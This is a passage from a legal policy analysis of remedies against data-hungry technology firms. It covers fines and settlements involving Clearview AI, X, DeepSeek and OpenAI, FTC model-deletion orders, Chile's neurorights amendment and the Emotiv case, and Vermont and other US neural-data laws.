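Google can't treat a European fine this way. Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) reports that the Irish authority fined it €403 million in September. Google could challenge the fine in court, but it couldn't ignore a final decision, because it has thousands of staff in Dublin and a very large advertising business across the EU. The fine is only a little over a tenth of 1 percent of its parent company's yearly revenue, so Google may well pay in full without losing much.

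Brazil used several kinds of leverage at once in its 2024 dispute with the social network X. X refused a Supreme Court judge's order to block certain accounts, and closed its Brazilian office after he threatened to arrest its legal representative. The judge then ordered internet providers to block X nationwide. He also froze the local accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Elon Musk controls through SpaceX, and the court took about 18 million reais (roughly $3 million) from the two companies to pay X's fines. After about five weeks offline, X had blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid the remaining fines. Losing millions of users probably mattered more to X than the money. Critics objected to using Starlink's money to pay X's fines, since X and SpaceX had different shareholders at the time.

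Regulators can use app stores to put pressure on developers with no local office. In January 2025 the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though people who had already installed it could often keep using it. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which required them to consider removing it in Germany. The European Commission is taking a similar approach to AI apps that make fake nude images of real people, which the EU has just banned with fines of up to €35 million. It is already asking Apple, Google and Meta how the apps reach users through their platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

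Clearview doesn't need European customers or a European app store listing, so it is close to the worst case for a regulator. A headset maker is easier to reach because its devices have to pass customs, its app usually has to be in Apple's or Google's store, and its customers pay by card.

A legislature can also gain leverage over a foreign company by requiring it to appoint a local representative, but only if the representative is liable for the company's debts. In 2021 the English High Court held that a person couldn't sue a company's GDPR representative in place of the company. A legislature could make the representative jointly liable, or require a deposit before a company may sell in the country.

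### The American settlement with Clearview

American courts have jurisdiction over Clearview, which has its headquarters in New York, but the company didn't have enough money to pay a large award. After *The New York Times* exposed Clearview in January 2020, people sued it across the country, and a federal court in Illinois combined eleven of the cases. According to Hamilton's *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a retired judge who mediated attested that the company could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. With BIPA damages of $1,000 or more per person, a win for the plaintiffs at trial would probably have bankrupted it.

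The lawyers instead agreed that the claimants would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview if the company was sold or listed on a stock exchange. The court-appointed settlement master could also sell the stake or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17 percent of the revenue Clearview had earned since the court's final approval. The stake was worth about $51.75 million, based on a January 2024 valuation of about $225 million. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

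All eight people who originally represented the claimants refused the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that a coalition of 23 state attorneys general also opposed it. Two claimants appealed with help from the campaign group Public Citizen, arguing that the deal tied people's compensation to the growth of the business they had sued to stop.

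On 13 July 2026 the appeals court cancelled the approval because nobody had negotiated for the claimants who would get the fewest shares. The settlement gave ten shares to each claimant from Illinois, five to each from California, New York or Virginia, and one to each of the others. The judges found nothing inherently wrong with paying claimants in equity or leaving out an injunction. Winning an injunction would almost certainly have required a trial, which might have used up the company's assets. They also thought many of the claims from outside Illinois were weak, because none of the laws behind them specifically covered biometric data. The case has gone back to the trial court.

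The 23 percent stake is a flawed deterrent because Clearview's value comes from the disputed database, and the deal leaves its owners with the other 77 percent and permission to keep operating. It would still have cost the founders something, which none of the European fines has done. Clearview's earlier settlement with civil liberties groups, which ended most sales to private companies, did more to change its conduct.

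### What each remedy does to a developer

| Remedy | What it costs the developer | Effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of one person's data | Almost nothing | None, unless the order also covers the model |
| Deletion of models trained on unlawful data | The model and everything spent on it | Destroys it, or forces the developer to train it again |
| Damages | Depends on how many people can sue | None |
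| Fine by share of revenue | Up to 4 percent under the GDPR, or 7 percent for practices the EU's AI Act bans | None |
| Injunction | Whatever use the order forbids | Can stop the developer from running or selling it, or require filters |
| Market ban | Revenue from one country | Unavailable there, unchanged elsewhere |
| Personal liability | Falls on the managers | None directly, but managers have a reason to check the training data |

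Deleting one person's data is the weakest remedy. In 2023 Austria's data protection authority ordered Clearview to delete a single complainant's data but imposed no fine or general ban. According to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*, a noyb lawyer said Clearview's processing seemed to be illegal only "if you complain". Chile's order to Emotiv also covered one man's recordings. Even 1,000 such orders a year would barely affect a company with millions of users.

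A developer that pays a fine or damages can keep using the model, so it can treat the payment as a cost of doing business. A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, but it is tiny for a start-up that has raised a lot of money and sold almost nothing. The GDPR also allows fines of up to €20 million regardless of revenue, which covers such start-ups if they have the money to pay.

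Orders against managers can outlast the company. In 2023 the FTC finalised an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive over a data breach. The order required him to set up a security program at any future company he ran that collected data on more than 25,000 people.

### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has gone furthest in ordering companies to destroy models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' photos to develop face recognition software that it sold to businesses. The app turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face data it had collected without consent, and any models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company behind a weight-loss app for children had to destroy algorithms built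 on data it had collected without parents' permission, and pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose cameras had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, had to delete its images and the algorithms built on them, and stop using face recognition for security for five years.

These orders became more useful to the FTC in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that it could not recover money for consumers through the type of lawsuit it usually used. But the companies agreed to the orders, so they are weak evidence of what a court would impose on a developer that contested its case. The orders may also have cost the companies less than they appear to. Everalbum, for example, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already released a new model trained without its app users' photos.

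Deletion can satisfy the deterrence condition even when *p* is very low. Suppose a developer spends €100 million on a model, and unlawful recordings add €1 million to its value. If a regulator makes it destroy the model, it loses 100 times what it gained, so the order deters it even when *p* is 1.3 percent. That ratio also makes the order hard to obtain, because a judge may think it disproportionate to destroy a €100 million model over 1 percent of its value. Where the unlawful data is almost the whole product, as at Clearview, deletion is easier to justify but takes little more than the gain. A company that loses only its gains when caught still profits on average if it is sometimes not caught.

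Applying an order to a trained model is also technically difficult. Each training example slightly changes the model's parameters, which can number in the billions, so one woman's recording isn't a separate record that anyone can find and erase. The reliable method is to train the model again without her data. Developers can plan ahead to reduce the retraining, for example by splitting the data into 20 parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. If someone withdraws her data, only the model trained on that part needs retraining. But the combined small models usually perform worse than a single large one.

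The alternative is *machine unlearning*, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen the data. It is much cheaper but harder to verify. In a 2024 experiment, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearned language models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After the researchers compressed the models to run on less memory, a routine step, the figure rose to 83 percent. Newer methods may do better, but a regulator that accepts unlearning should test the model in the form customers use.

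The European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that an authority's power to order deletion can extend to a whole unlawful dataset or, in some cases, the model itself. No regulator seems to have ordered such a deletion for a leading chatbot. A drafter who wants this remedy should extend it to any model derived from the data, including a new model trained on the old one's answers, because otherwise the developer could keep most of the benefit.

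### Italy's fine on OpenAI

A court overturned the best-known European fine on a chatbot developer. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked the service ten days later and kept investigating after the service returned. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a media campaign about how it trains its models. The authority had found, among other things, that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the leak and had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data.

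OpenAI called the fine nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which implies revenue of about €750,000. If that revenue were all a developer gained from the breach, the fine would deter it as long as it expected at least a 5 percent chance of paying. But Italian revenue is a poor measure of the gain, because OpenAI could use what its models learned from Italians' data to sell subscriptions worldwide.

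The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled all of it, including the media campaign, on 18 March 2026. According to Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court ruled on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the leak, but it had set one up in Ireland by February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. Under the GDPR's lead authority system, that normally puts the Irish regulator in charge. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the case as evidence of a structural weakness, because a company under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office.

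Legislators could apply the lead authority rule only to investigations that start after a company moves, which would remove the incentive to move during an investigation. As things stand, the Irish authority would probably have to rebuild much of the case several years after the events. Any further appeal in Italy would go to the country's highest court, which considers only points of law.

The annulled decision was the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). So far, OpenAI has lost nothing from it except legal costs. The temporary block in 2023 achieved more, since OpenAI changed its service within weeks. Now that OpenAI has an Irish office, authorities in other EU countries can impose such a block only in an emergency, and for no more than three months.

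## Chile's brain-activity amendment, tested

The European cases against Clearview AI and OpenAI relied on ordinary data protection law. Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity. In 2023 its Supreme Court became the first national high court to rule against a company over its handling of brain recordings.

### From five rights to one clause

The idea reached Chile through the Congreso del Futuro, a science conference that the Senate organises, where the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste had presented his group's proposals. On 7 October 2020, Guido Girardi, a senator and doctor, proposed a constitutional amendment with four senators from other parties. Their motion, printed in Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), lists five rights from Yuste's group: mental privacy, personal identity and autonomy, free will and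 self-determination, equal access to cognitive enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms.

The senators didn't write these five rights into their draft clause, which was a general ban on altering people's minds or bodies without consent. Over the following year it went through several versions:

| Version | Who has the duty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Original motion, October 2020 | Every "authority or individual" | Using technology to increase, decrease or disturb a person's integrity without consent |
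| Government's proposal, January 2021 | Nobody in particular | Respect for life and integrity in scientific progress, with no mention of the brain |
| Girardi's proposal, January 2021 | Anyone who accesses neural activity | Accessing, recording or intervening, only where a law allows it and the person consents |
| Final text, October 2021 | Congress | Rules for using technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and information from it |

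The government wanted general wording. Andrés Couve, the science minister and a neuroscientist, told the senators that a detailed clause could disturb the constitution's other rights. Lorena Donoso, a law professor at the University of Chile, preferred language that wasn't tied to one technology. Advisers to the ministry and the senators then wrote the compromise.

The original motion would have bound companies directly (horizontal effect), but it prohibited altering a person, and a company that only stores a recording might not be altering anyone. Girardi's version would have covered recording and required consent in every case. The compromise covers the recordings but drops the consent rule and the duty on individuals.

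Under the final text, scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their life and their physical and mental integrity. A statute must set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using such technology on people, and must "especially safeguard" brain activity and the information that comes from it. The version the Senate passed only required the statute to "tend" towards safeguarding them. The word "neurorights" doesn't appear. The text gives a definite task only to Congress, which has to write the statute. A judge could read the amendment's first sentence as binding companies too, but it doesn't specify what a headset maker has to do.

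Constitutional amendments needed the votes of two thirds of the members of each chamber. The Senate approved the original motion in principle with 37 votes and the compromise with 39, out of 43 senators, and nobody voted against either. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri report in *Neuroderechos en Chile* (2026) that the Chamber of Deputies approved the amendment in principle by 143 votes to none, with one abstention. They worry that such agreement hides a lack of real debate. The vote was easy, since the final clause required nothing of any company or ministry until Congress passed another law.

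The sponsors' decision to place the clause beside the right to life did have a practical effect, because people can enforce that part of the constitution through a *protection action*. This is an urgent request to an appeal court to stop an illegal or arbitrary act that violates or threatens certain constitutional rights. Like Colombia's tutela, it can be used against private parties and doesn't require a lawyer. The claimant must be personally affected, and the court can order a company to act but doesn't award damages.

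### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi, who had just left the Senate, used this procedure. He ordered an Insight, a headband that records the brain's electrical activity, from the website of the San Francisco company Emotiv. It arrived on 21 March 2022. He accepted the terms and chose the free version of the software. Emotiv kept his recordings in its cloud, but the free version didn't let him export them.

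According to the judgment of Chile's Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023), he argued that this exposed him to hacking, surveillance, re-identification and the sale of his data. He also complained that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after users closed their accounts. He asked the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy for Chilean users, stop selling the Insight in Chile until it did, and delete his data.

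Emotiv replied that these risks were hypothetical and that Girardi had expressly consented. It said he could have withdrawn his consent at any time, but had never asked for deletion or answered its emails. It also argued that Chile's privacy law no longer covered the research data because the data was anonymised. The Public Health Institute, which regulates medical products, reported that the Insight needed no authorisation. The customs service reported that importing the device did require a customs destination certificate, which the service couldn't find.

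The Santiago Court of Appeals ruled against Girardi on 24 May 2023. According to Pino Pino's *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* (2025), the court treated the dispute as a matter of contract and data protection. Girardi had agreed to the terms at every step and had shown only abstract risks, whereas a protection action requires a concrete threat. The judges still ordered Emotiv to delete his data within 15 days, because the company was willing to do so.

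On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed the decision. It cited the amendment, which it called "a direct mandate of protection", several international declarations on science, and a 2006 Chilean law that requires a person's prior, express and informed consent to scientific research on them. The judges held that Emotiv couldn't avoid this requirement by anonymising the data, and that a customer who accepts a device's terms hasn't agreed to take part in research. They also held that the relevant authority must examine a technology that reads something as private as brain activity before it goes on sale. Emotiv had therefore violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy by selling the Insight without all the relevant authorisations and without a health evaluation.

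The orders were narrower than this reasoning. The judges told the health and customs authorities to use their powers to ensure that the device's sale and data handling complied with the law. They told Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about Girardi's use of the headset, but did not order it to change its privacy policy or stop selling the Insight. Deletion was the only specific request Girardi won, and the lower court had already granted it while rejecting his case.

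The Supreme Court's deletion order may still have been broader in one respect, because it covered all information stored in connection with his use of the device. That arguably includes the research copies Emotiv kept after users left. The lower court had accepted the company's privacy practices as lawful.

### What followed

The Public Health Institute completed its evaluation in 2024. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that the institute's rules depend on what a device is for, not on whether it measures the brain. Emotiv offered the Insight for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment, so the institute concluded that the headset was not a medical device and fell outside its ordinary remit. The institute had told the judges essentially the same thing before they ruled. A headset maker can apparently avoid Chile's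 health regulator by making no medical claims, even if its device collects the same signals as a hospital machine.

Chile requires the customs certificate mainly for goods under health control, so this finding probably weakened the customs objection too. Emotiv sells to Chileans online from California, so stopping its parcels at the border would have been one of the few ways to put pressure on it.

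The judgment set no deadline for either authority and required no report back. Emotiv didn't have to prove that it had deleted Girardi's data or disclose what it did with other Chileans' recordings. The ruling therefore created no official record of whether the company changed its practice. Stanford Law School and Belisario et al., both writing in 2026, still treat Girardi's case as the only court test of the clause.

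Chile has not yet passed the statute that the amendment requires. Girardi and his allies introduced it as a bill, Boletín 13.828-19, in 2020 alongside the amendment. The bill has passed the Senate, and in April 2026 a Chamber committee was still hearing presentations on it and had invited Yuste to speak. Belisario and colleagues had thought the bill unlikely to revive. In September, *Neuroprotección* (Arab, 2026), a column on the investigative news site CIPER, still described neuroprotection as the principle missing from Chile's digital policy.

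Doctors and lawyers have slowed the bill by objecting to its strict consent requirement for neurotechnology, a term it defines very broadly. Critics cited by Belisario and colleagues fear that it would stop people who can't communicate from using a brain-computer interface, because they can't consent first. It might also obstruct brain monitoring during surgery or emergency treatment after a stroke. These problems look fixable, for example with exceptions for emergencies and for consent by a representative, but they show how much the amendment's general wording left for Congress to work out.

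Chile's new data protection law may help headset users sooner. Law 21.719, which Congress passed in 2024, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 and creates the country's first data protection authority. Under the 1999 law it overhauls, people had to go to court themselves, and the largest fine was less than 4,000 dollars. The new authority can impose fines of up to about 1.5 million dollars, or up to 4 percent of annual revenue when a larger company repeats a very serious breach. The law also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile. It doesn't name neural data, but brain recordings may well count as health data or as part of a person's "biological profile", both of which the law treats as sensitive.

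### Did the amendment do any work?

Critics argue that the amendment added nothing. Belisario and colleagues point out that Chile's constitution already protected mental integrity, privacy and personal data. The group includes Alejandra Zúñiga Fajuri, one of the amendment's most persistent opponents. They compare the amendment to claiming that the invention of a new weapon changes the right to life. They also quote the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz's warning against confusing expertise in neuroscience with expertise in regulation. Girardi gave this warning some support when he told the Senate that Yuste's group had written the whole reform. But government and Senate advisers had more influence on the final wording, and they removed most of what the neuroscientists had wanted.

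Yuste told the senators that Chile would be the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. He and Girardi always presented the amendment as a foundation for the bill. Ienca and Andorno argued in 2017 that existing human rights might not be enough for neurotechnology. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, by Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, makes the most specific version of this argument. Data protection law covers information about an identifiable person, but a recording that is untraceable today may become traceable as techniques improve, and software may later extract information that nobody could read from it when the person consented. Stanford Law School adds that the amendment gives information "derived from" brain activity a constitutional status that ordinary privacy law doesn't, which could matter for a stress or attention score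 that a program calculates from the raw signal.

One way to test these claims is to take each part of the ruling and ask whether the judges needed the amendment for it:

| Part of the ruling | Other legal basis | Practical result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of Girardi's data | Privacy law and Emotiv's own policy | One user's data, which the lower court had already ordered deleted |
| Separate consent for research | The 2006 law on research | A rule that could help every user, but nobody had to check compliance |
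| Customs review | Import rules | Little, once the device was not medical |
| Health evaluation before sale | None that the judges identified | The health authority found it had no ordinary jurisdiction |

The critics are clearly right about the first three. The judges relied on a statute passed 15 years before the amendment even for their answer on anonymised data, the defenders' best example of a gap in privacy law. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues accept that the court could have protected brain data by treating it as sensitive under existing law.

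Pino Pino goes further and argues that the judges mentioned the amendment but never used it. He is right that they didn't interpret its wording. But the amendment is the most plausible source of their requirement for an evaluation before sale, since the health authority had told them that no existing rule required one. Belisario and colleagues note that the court was anticipating the pending bill, which would give the health authority this role. So the amendment probably did contribute something new, but only the evaluation requirement, which achieved less than the rest of the ruling because the authority had no statutory power to carry it out.

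The amendment may also have made the judges more willing to hear the case. Pino Pino suggests it did, because he thinks a protection action based on such abstract risks would normally have failed. If he is right, the defenders have a point about status, and Madison's hope that a declaration could support an appeal to public opinion extends to judges. But Girardi was also a prominent former politician with a well-prepared case and much press attention, so we can't tell from this one case how much the clause itself mattered.

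Belisario and colleagues call the lawsuit a *mise en scène* (a staged performance) meant to lend legitimacy to the pending bill. Campaigners often choose their test cases, and a staged case can still set a useful precedent. The choice of plaintiff was a more serious problem, because a doctor who had sponsored the amendment was a poor example of a customer who didn't know what he was agreeing to. A case about an employee whose boss made her wear a headset would have tested consent much better.

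### The five tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Weak | Congress clearly does, and companies only through a judge's interpretation |
| Who can sue? | Strong for individuals | Anyone personally affected can bring a protection action, but not on behalf of the public |
| Will a court act? | Partly | Two courts disagreed, and the higher one sided with the claimant |
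| Will a regulator look? | Not so far | The health authority found the device outside its remit, and the data protection authority is new |
| Does the remedy cost more than the breach gains? | No | Emotiv had to delete one person's data and paid no fine or damages |

The results are weak mostly because Congress hasn't passed a statute to implement the amendment. A statute could name the companies that must comply, give an authority power over non-medical headsets, and set a penalty. Chilean law offers no obvious way to sue Congress for failing to pass one. Brazil's public servants waited 19 years in a similar position. Chile's experience so far is consistent with the cross-country finding that amendments alone have no lasting effect.

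The action's strength is its speed. The Supreme Court ruled less than 17 months after Girardi received his headset, while the British courts took longer to decide Ed Bridges's challenge to facial recognition. Other Chileans could file the same request and have a reasonable chance of getting their recordings deleted, but most would find it easier to ask the company by email.

Until the new data law, Emotiv had almost no financial reason to treat Chilean users better than the law elsewhere required. If the new authority can fine a company 1.5 million dollars but does so in only 1.3 percent of cases, as in Europe, the expected fine for a breach is about 20,000 dollars. That might deter a company with a few hundred Chilean customers, but not one that trains a profitable product on recordings from all over the country.

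## Cognitive rights in Vermont, other US states and UNESCO

Chile's amendment has waited five years for a statute to put it into effect. Vermont's declaration of neurological rights became law on 18 May 2026, and 29 days later, on 16 June, the governor signed a general privacy law that covers brain recordings. The next day he signed a law against AI therapy without a human therapist. Legislators didn't write these laws to implement one another, and they chose a different enforcement design for each. Vermont therefore offers a rare chance to compare enforcement designs within one state and a short period.

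### Three Vermont laws

Fourteen members of the Vermont General Assembly introduced the declaration (Act 101) as a much stronger bill. It would have prohibited collecting or sharing neural data from a brain-computer interface without written consent, and required anyone who received a withdrawal of consent to destroy the records within ten days. Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $10,000, and consumers could have sued. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that legislators removed all of these provisions. The version the House passed, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), also replaced "cognitive liberty" with non-discrimination in the list of rights.

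The final act lists the six rights and requires the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027. Some of the rights are hard to interpret without the deleted clauses. For example, each individual has the right to "change an individual's decision regarding neurotechnology", which taken literally lets anyone change anyone else's decision. A clause on withdrawing consent made the meaning clear in the original bill. Another right is protection from "neurotechnological interventions of the mind". It omits the word "unauthorized", so it could cover an implant that a patient chose to treat depression.

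Pauzauskie, a neurologist, defended the bill to legislators in *The Recognition and Protection of Neurological Rights* (2026) because it "begins to define a category of rights" specific to the brain, but the act contains no definitions. Even specialists can overstate what the act does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) describes it as creating privacy standards for neural data, which was the purpose of the original bill, though it also notes that the act has no enforcement mechanism.

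The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (Act 156, 2026), the therapy law, declares no rights but gives people the most power to sue. A company may not offer mental health services to the public unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Professionals may use AI tools if they review and approve the services. A company that breaks the rule on offering services also violates the state's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and consumers can enforce.

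Under that act, a consumer can recover either her losses or the price she paid, plus lawyer's fees and up to three times that price. Someone who paid $20 a month for a therapy chatbot could claim up to $960 after a year. Someone who used a free one would have to prove a loss, because the refund and the extra damages are both based on the price paid.

The main uncertainty is which chatbots the therapy law covers. The law applies to communication "intended to diagnose or treat" a mental health concern, and its examples include reassurance or empathy in response to distress. According to PPC Land (2026), this is broad enough to cover products that don't present themselves as clinical. The developer of a general chatbot will probably argue that it never intended to treat anyone. The original neurological rights bill had a better test, since it also covered any chatbot that "a reasonable person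 would believe" could provide therapy.

The Vermont General Assembly's privacy law, *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (Act 145, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2028. A company will need consent to process neural data and to sell it, and may use the data only as far as "reasonably necessary" for the purpose for which it was collected. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, so a company couldn't rely on them as Emotiv did in Chile.

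The law has several gaps:

- It covers a company that handles sensitive data only if the company has data on at least 3,000 Vermont residents, or meets one of two other size tests. Cooley calls this a low bar, but Vermont has only about 650,000 people. A headset maker with the same share of customers in every state would need about 1.6 million nationwide to reach it.
- It excludes people acting as employees, such as a lorry driver whose employer makes him wear a fatigue headband.
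- Its duties don't restrict "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products". Cooley treats it as an open question whether a company may train its own AI models on customers' recordings. This exception suggests that it often may, without consent, if it can show that the use is necessary and proportionate.
- Its definition of a sale leaves out transfers in a bankruptcy, although a bankrupt company's fingerprint database was what prompted Illinois to pass BIPA.

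| Test | Declaration (Act 101) | Therapy law (Act 156) | Privacy law (Act 145) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Nobody in particular | Any organisation offering mental health services to the public | Companies above a size threshold |
| Who can sue? | Nobody under the act itself | Attorney general and consumers | Attorney general |
| Will a court act? | It has no rule to apply | Probably, once it decides what counts as therapy | Only if the attorney general sues |
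| Will a regulator look? | The council can study but not investigate | Attorney general, and licensing boards for professionals | Attorney general, who can demand companies' risk assessments |
| Does the remedy cost more than the breach gains? | No remedy | Perhaps, through penalties | Perhaps, but not for a breach that a company can correct before mid-2029 |

Snell & Wilmer's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* puts the maximum civil penalty under the privacy law at $10,000 per violation. The therapy law relies on the same consumer statute, so the same maximum should apply there. But until 30 June 2029, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct any correctable breach of the privacy law before suing. A company can therefore commit a correctable breach, wait for the notice and then comply without paying a penalty.

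The act states that legislators chose not to let consumers sue, that the attorney general "will bear the burden" of enforcement, and that the legislature may consider private suits if the money for it doesn't follow. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026), the same governor had vetoed a privacy bill with a limited private right of action in 2024. Yet in 2026 he signed a law on genetic tests that consumers can enforce in court, so Vermonters will be able to sue a company for misusing their DNA but not their brain recordings. Until June 2028, they must give the company 30 days to correct the breach before suing.

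The attorney general must also report each December how many notices the office issued and how many led to lawsuits or trials. The report will make inaction visible, which New York City's hiring law did not do. It doesn't have to count complaints, so nobody will be able to calculate what share of them led to action.

### One wristband, five answers

Vermont followed Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut, which had already added neural data to existing privacy laws. Those four states' definitions sound alike but cover different things, as a wristband that Meta sells with its smart glasses shows. When a person decides to move a finger, nerves carry the command to muscles in the forearm, which produce small electrical signals. The band's sensors detect these signals, and software turns them into a click or a letter. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the band can detect the intention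 to move before any visible movement.

The brain and spinal cord make up the *central* nervous system, and the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body make up the *peripheral* nervous system. The wristband measures peripheral signals. Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data* (2024) notes that California extended its privacy law to peripheral data three days after Meta showed the device. Cyprus Mail's *A new frontier of data privacy in the US* (2024) reports that TechNet, a lobby group whose members include Meta, had tried to limit the bill to the central nervous system. The bill's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, replied that signals from the wrist can also give insight into mental states.

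| Law | Wristband reading muscle signals | Headband reading brain signals | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, since August 2024 | Only if the company uses the signals to identify people | Same | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California, since January 2025 | Probably, with extra protection only if the company infers something about the wearer | Yes, on the same condition | Privacy agency and attorney general |
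| Montana, since October 2025 | Probably not, since it excludes "motor activity" | Yes, but perhaps only if the company also handles genetic data | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, since July 2026 | Probably not, since it covers only the central nervous system | Yes | Attorney general |
| Vermont, from January 2028 | Probably not, for the same reason as Connecticut | Yes, above the size threshold | Attorney general |

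*The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four laws and is the source for most of these limits. Colorado's law covers neural data only when it is used for identification. Victory doubts that this includes many consumer products, since companies don't currently use brain signals to identify customers. Montana added neural data to its genetic privacy law, but the law still applies only to companies that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. Legislators may have left that wording unchanged by accident, but an ordinary headset maker could have no duties under the law as a result.

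The duties differ too. Colorado and Connecticut require consent before a company processes neural data. California lets companies process it without consent, but customers can then opt out of sales or limit other uses, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Connecticut also requires a written risk assessment, according to Spivack and Victory's *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (2025). However, California's law covers employees, according to Mathews's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025), so the lorry driver would have some protection there.

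No state seems to have brought a public enforcement action over neural data. The law firms Davis Wright Tremaine and Cooley advise companies that would want to know about one, and neither firm mentions any. Connecticut's law is only five months old, but Colorado's has been in force for more than two years. A federal bill that would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data hasn't advanced.

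The Neurorights Foundation's 2024 survey of 30 consumer companies dates from before any of these laws took effect, so it could serve as a baseline for judging whether the laws have changed anything. It found that 29 companies had no meaningful limits on their access to neural data. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that about 22 had a privacy policy covering their devices, and 18 gave customers no information about neural data specifically. The foundation campaigns for such laws, and privacy policies show only what companies promise, but anyone can check the documents.

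The foundation doesn't appear to have repeated the survey. A repeat should compare the terms each company offers in different states. Better terms only for residents of Colorado or California would be good evidence that the laws caused them. If terms improved everywhere, the cause might be publicity or customers' expectations.

### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's 2025 recommendation covers more kinds of data than the American laws but has much less force. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), it protects neural data and other information that could reveal mental states. It would cover a stress score based on heart rate, and the wristband's signals whenever they revealed such states.

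A draft of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025) asks member states to take "whatever legislative or other measures may be required". CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* lists what governments should regulate, including mental privacy, fair access to treatments and misuse by employers or sellers. Beyond data, it also describes a concern about products that influence behaviour or make people dependent. The recommendation also addresses private companies, though Inside Privacy reports only that they should "consider" its provisions.

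Delegates adopted the recommendation in Samarkand on 5 November 2025, and Smedley (2025) gives 12 November as the date it entered into force. The text isn't binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit it to their competent authorities, usually parliament or the relevant ministry, within a year of the end of the conference, and later to report on what they did. The year ended in mid-November 2026, and UNESCO can't penalize a state that missed the deadline.

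UNESCO's follow-up is mostly advice. It plans to help governments review their policies, draw up roadmaps and train staff, according to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*. This may help a ministry that wants to legislate and lacks the expertise, but a government that doesn't want to legislate can ignore it. The United States, where Meta and Emotiv are based, is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026 and will then have no duty to report.

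A court could still give the recommendation some effect. Chile's Supreme Court cited international declarations on science when it ruled against Emotiv, and a judge elsewhere could use the recommendation in the same way to interpret a vague national right. Otherwise, the best measure of its influence will be how many states pass binding laws in line with it. Several were already passing such laws before 2025, so a simple count would exaggerate UNESCO's influence.

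### Drafting a right that binds

If Vermont's council wants to turn the first right on the state's list, "mental and neural data privacy", into a rule for companies, it could draw on bills from other states. Cooley (2026) counted nine bills on neural data in six states in the first six weeks of 2026, and two from Illinois contain most of what Vermont's declaration lacks. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2994* (2026) would extend the state's genetic privacy law to neural data, while its *Protection of Neural Data Act* (2026), or HB 5179, would create a separate law.

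Neither bill has passed. LegiScan's *IL SB2994* (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead in committee, with its last action in May. HB 5179 went back to the House Rules Committee in March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5179* (2026). The simplest proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2984* (2025), would have added neural data to BIPA, but it also went back to the Rules Committee.

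**What the right covers.** The first missing clause is a definition:

> "Neural data" means information that a device generates by measuring activity in a person's central or peripheral nervous system, including the electrical signals that nerves trigger in muscles, and anything calculated from that information.

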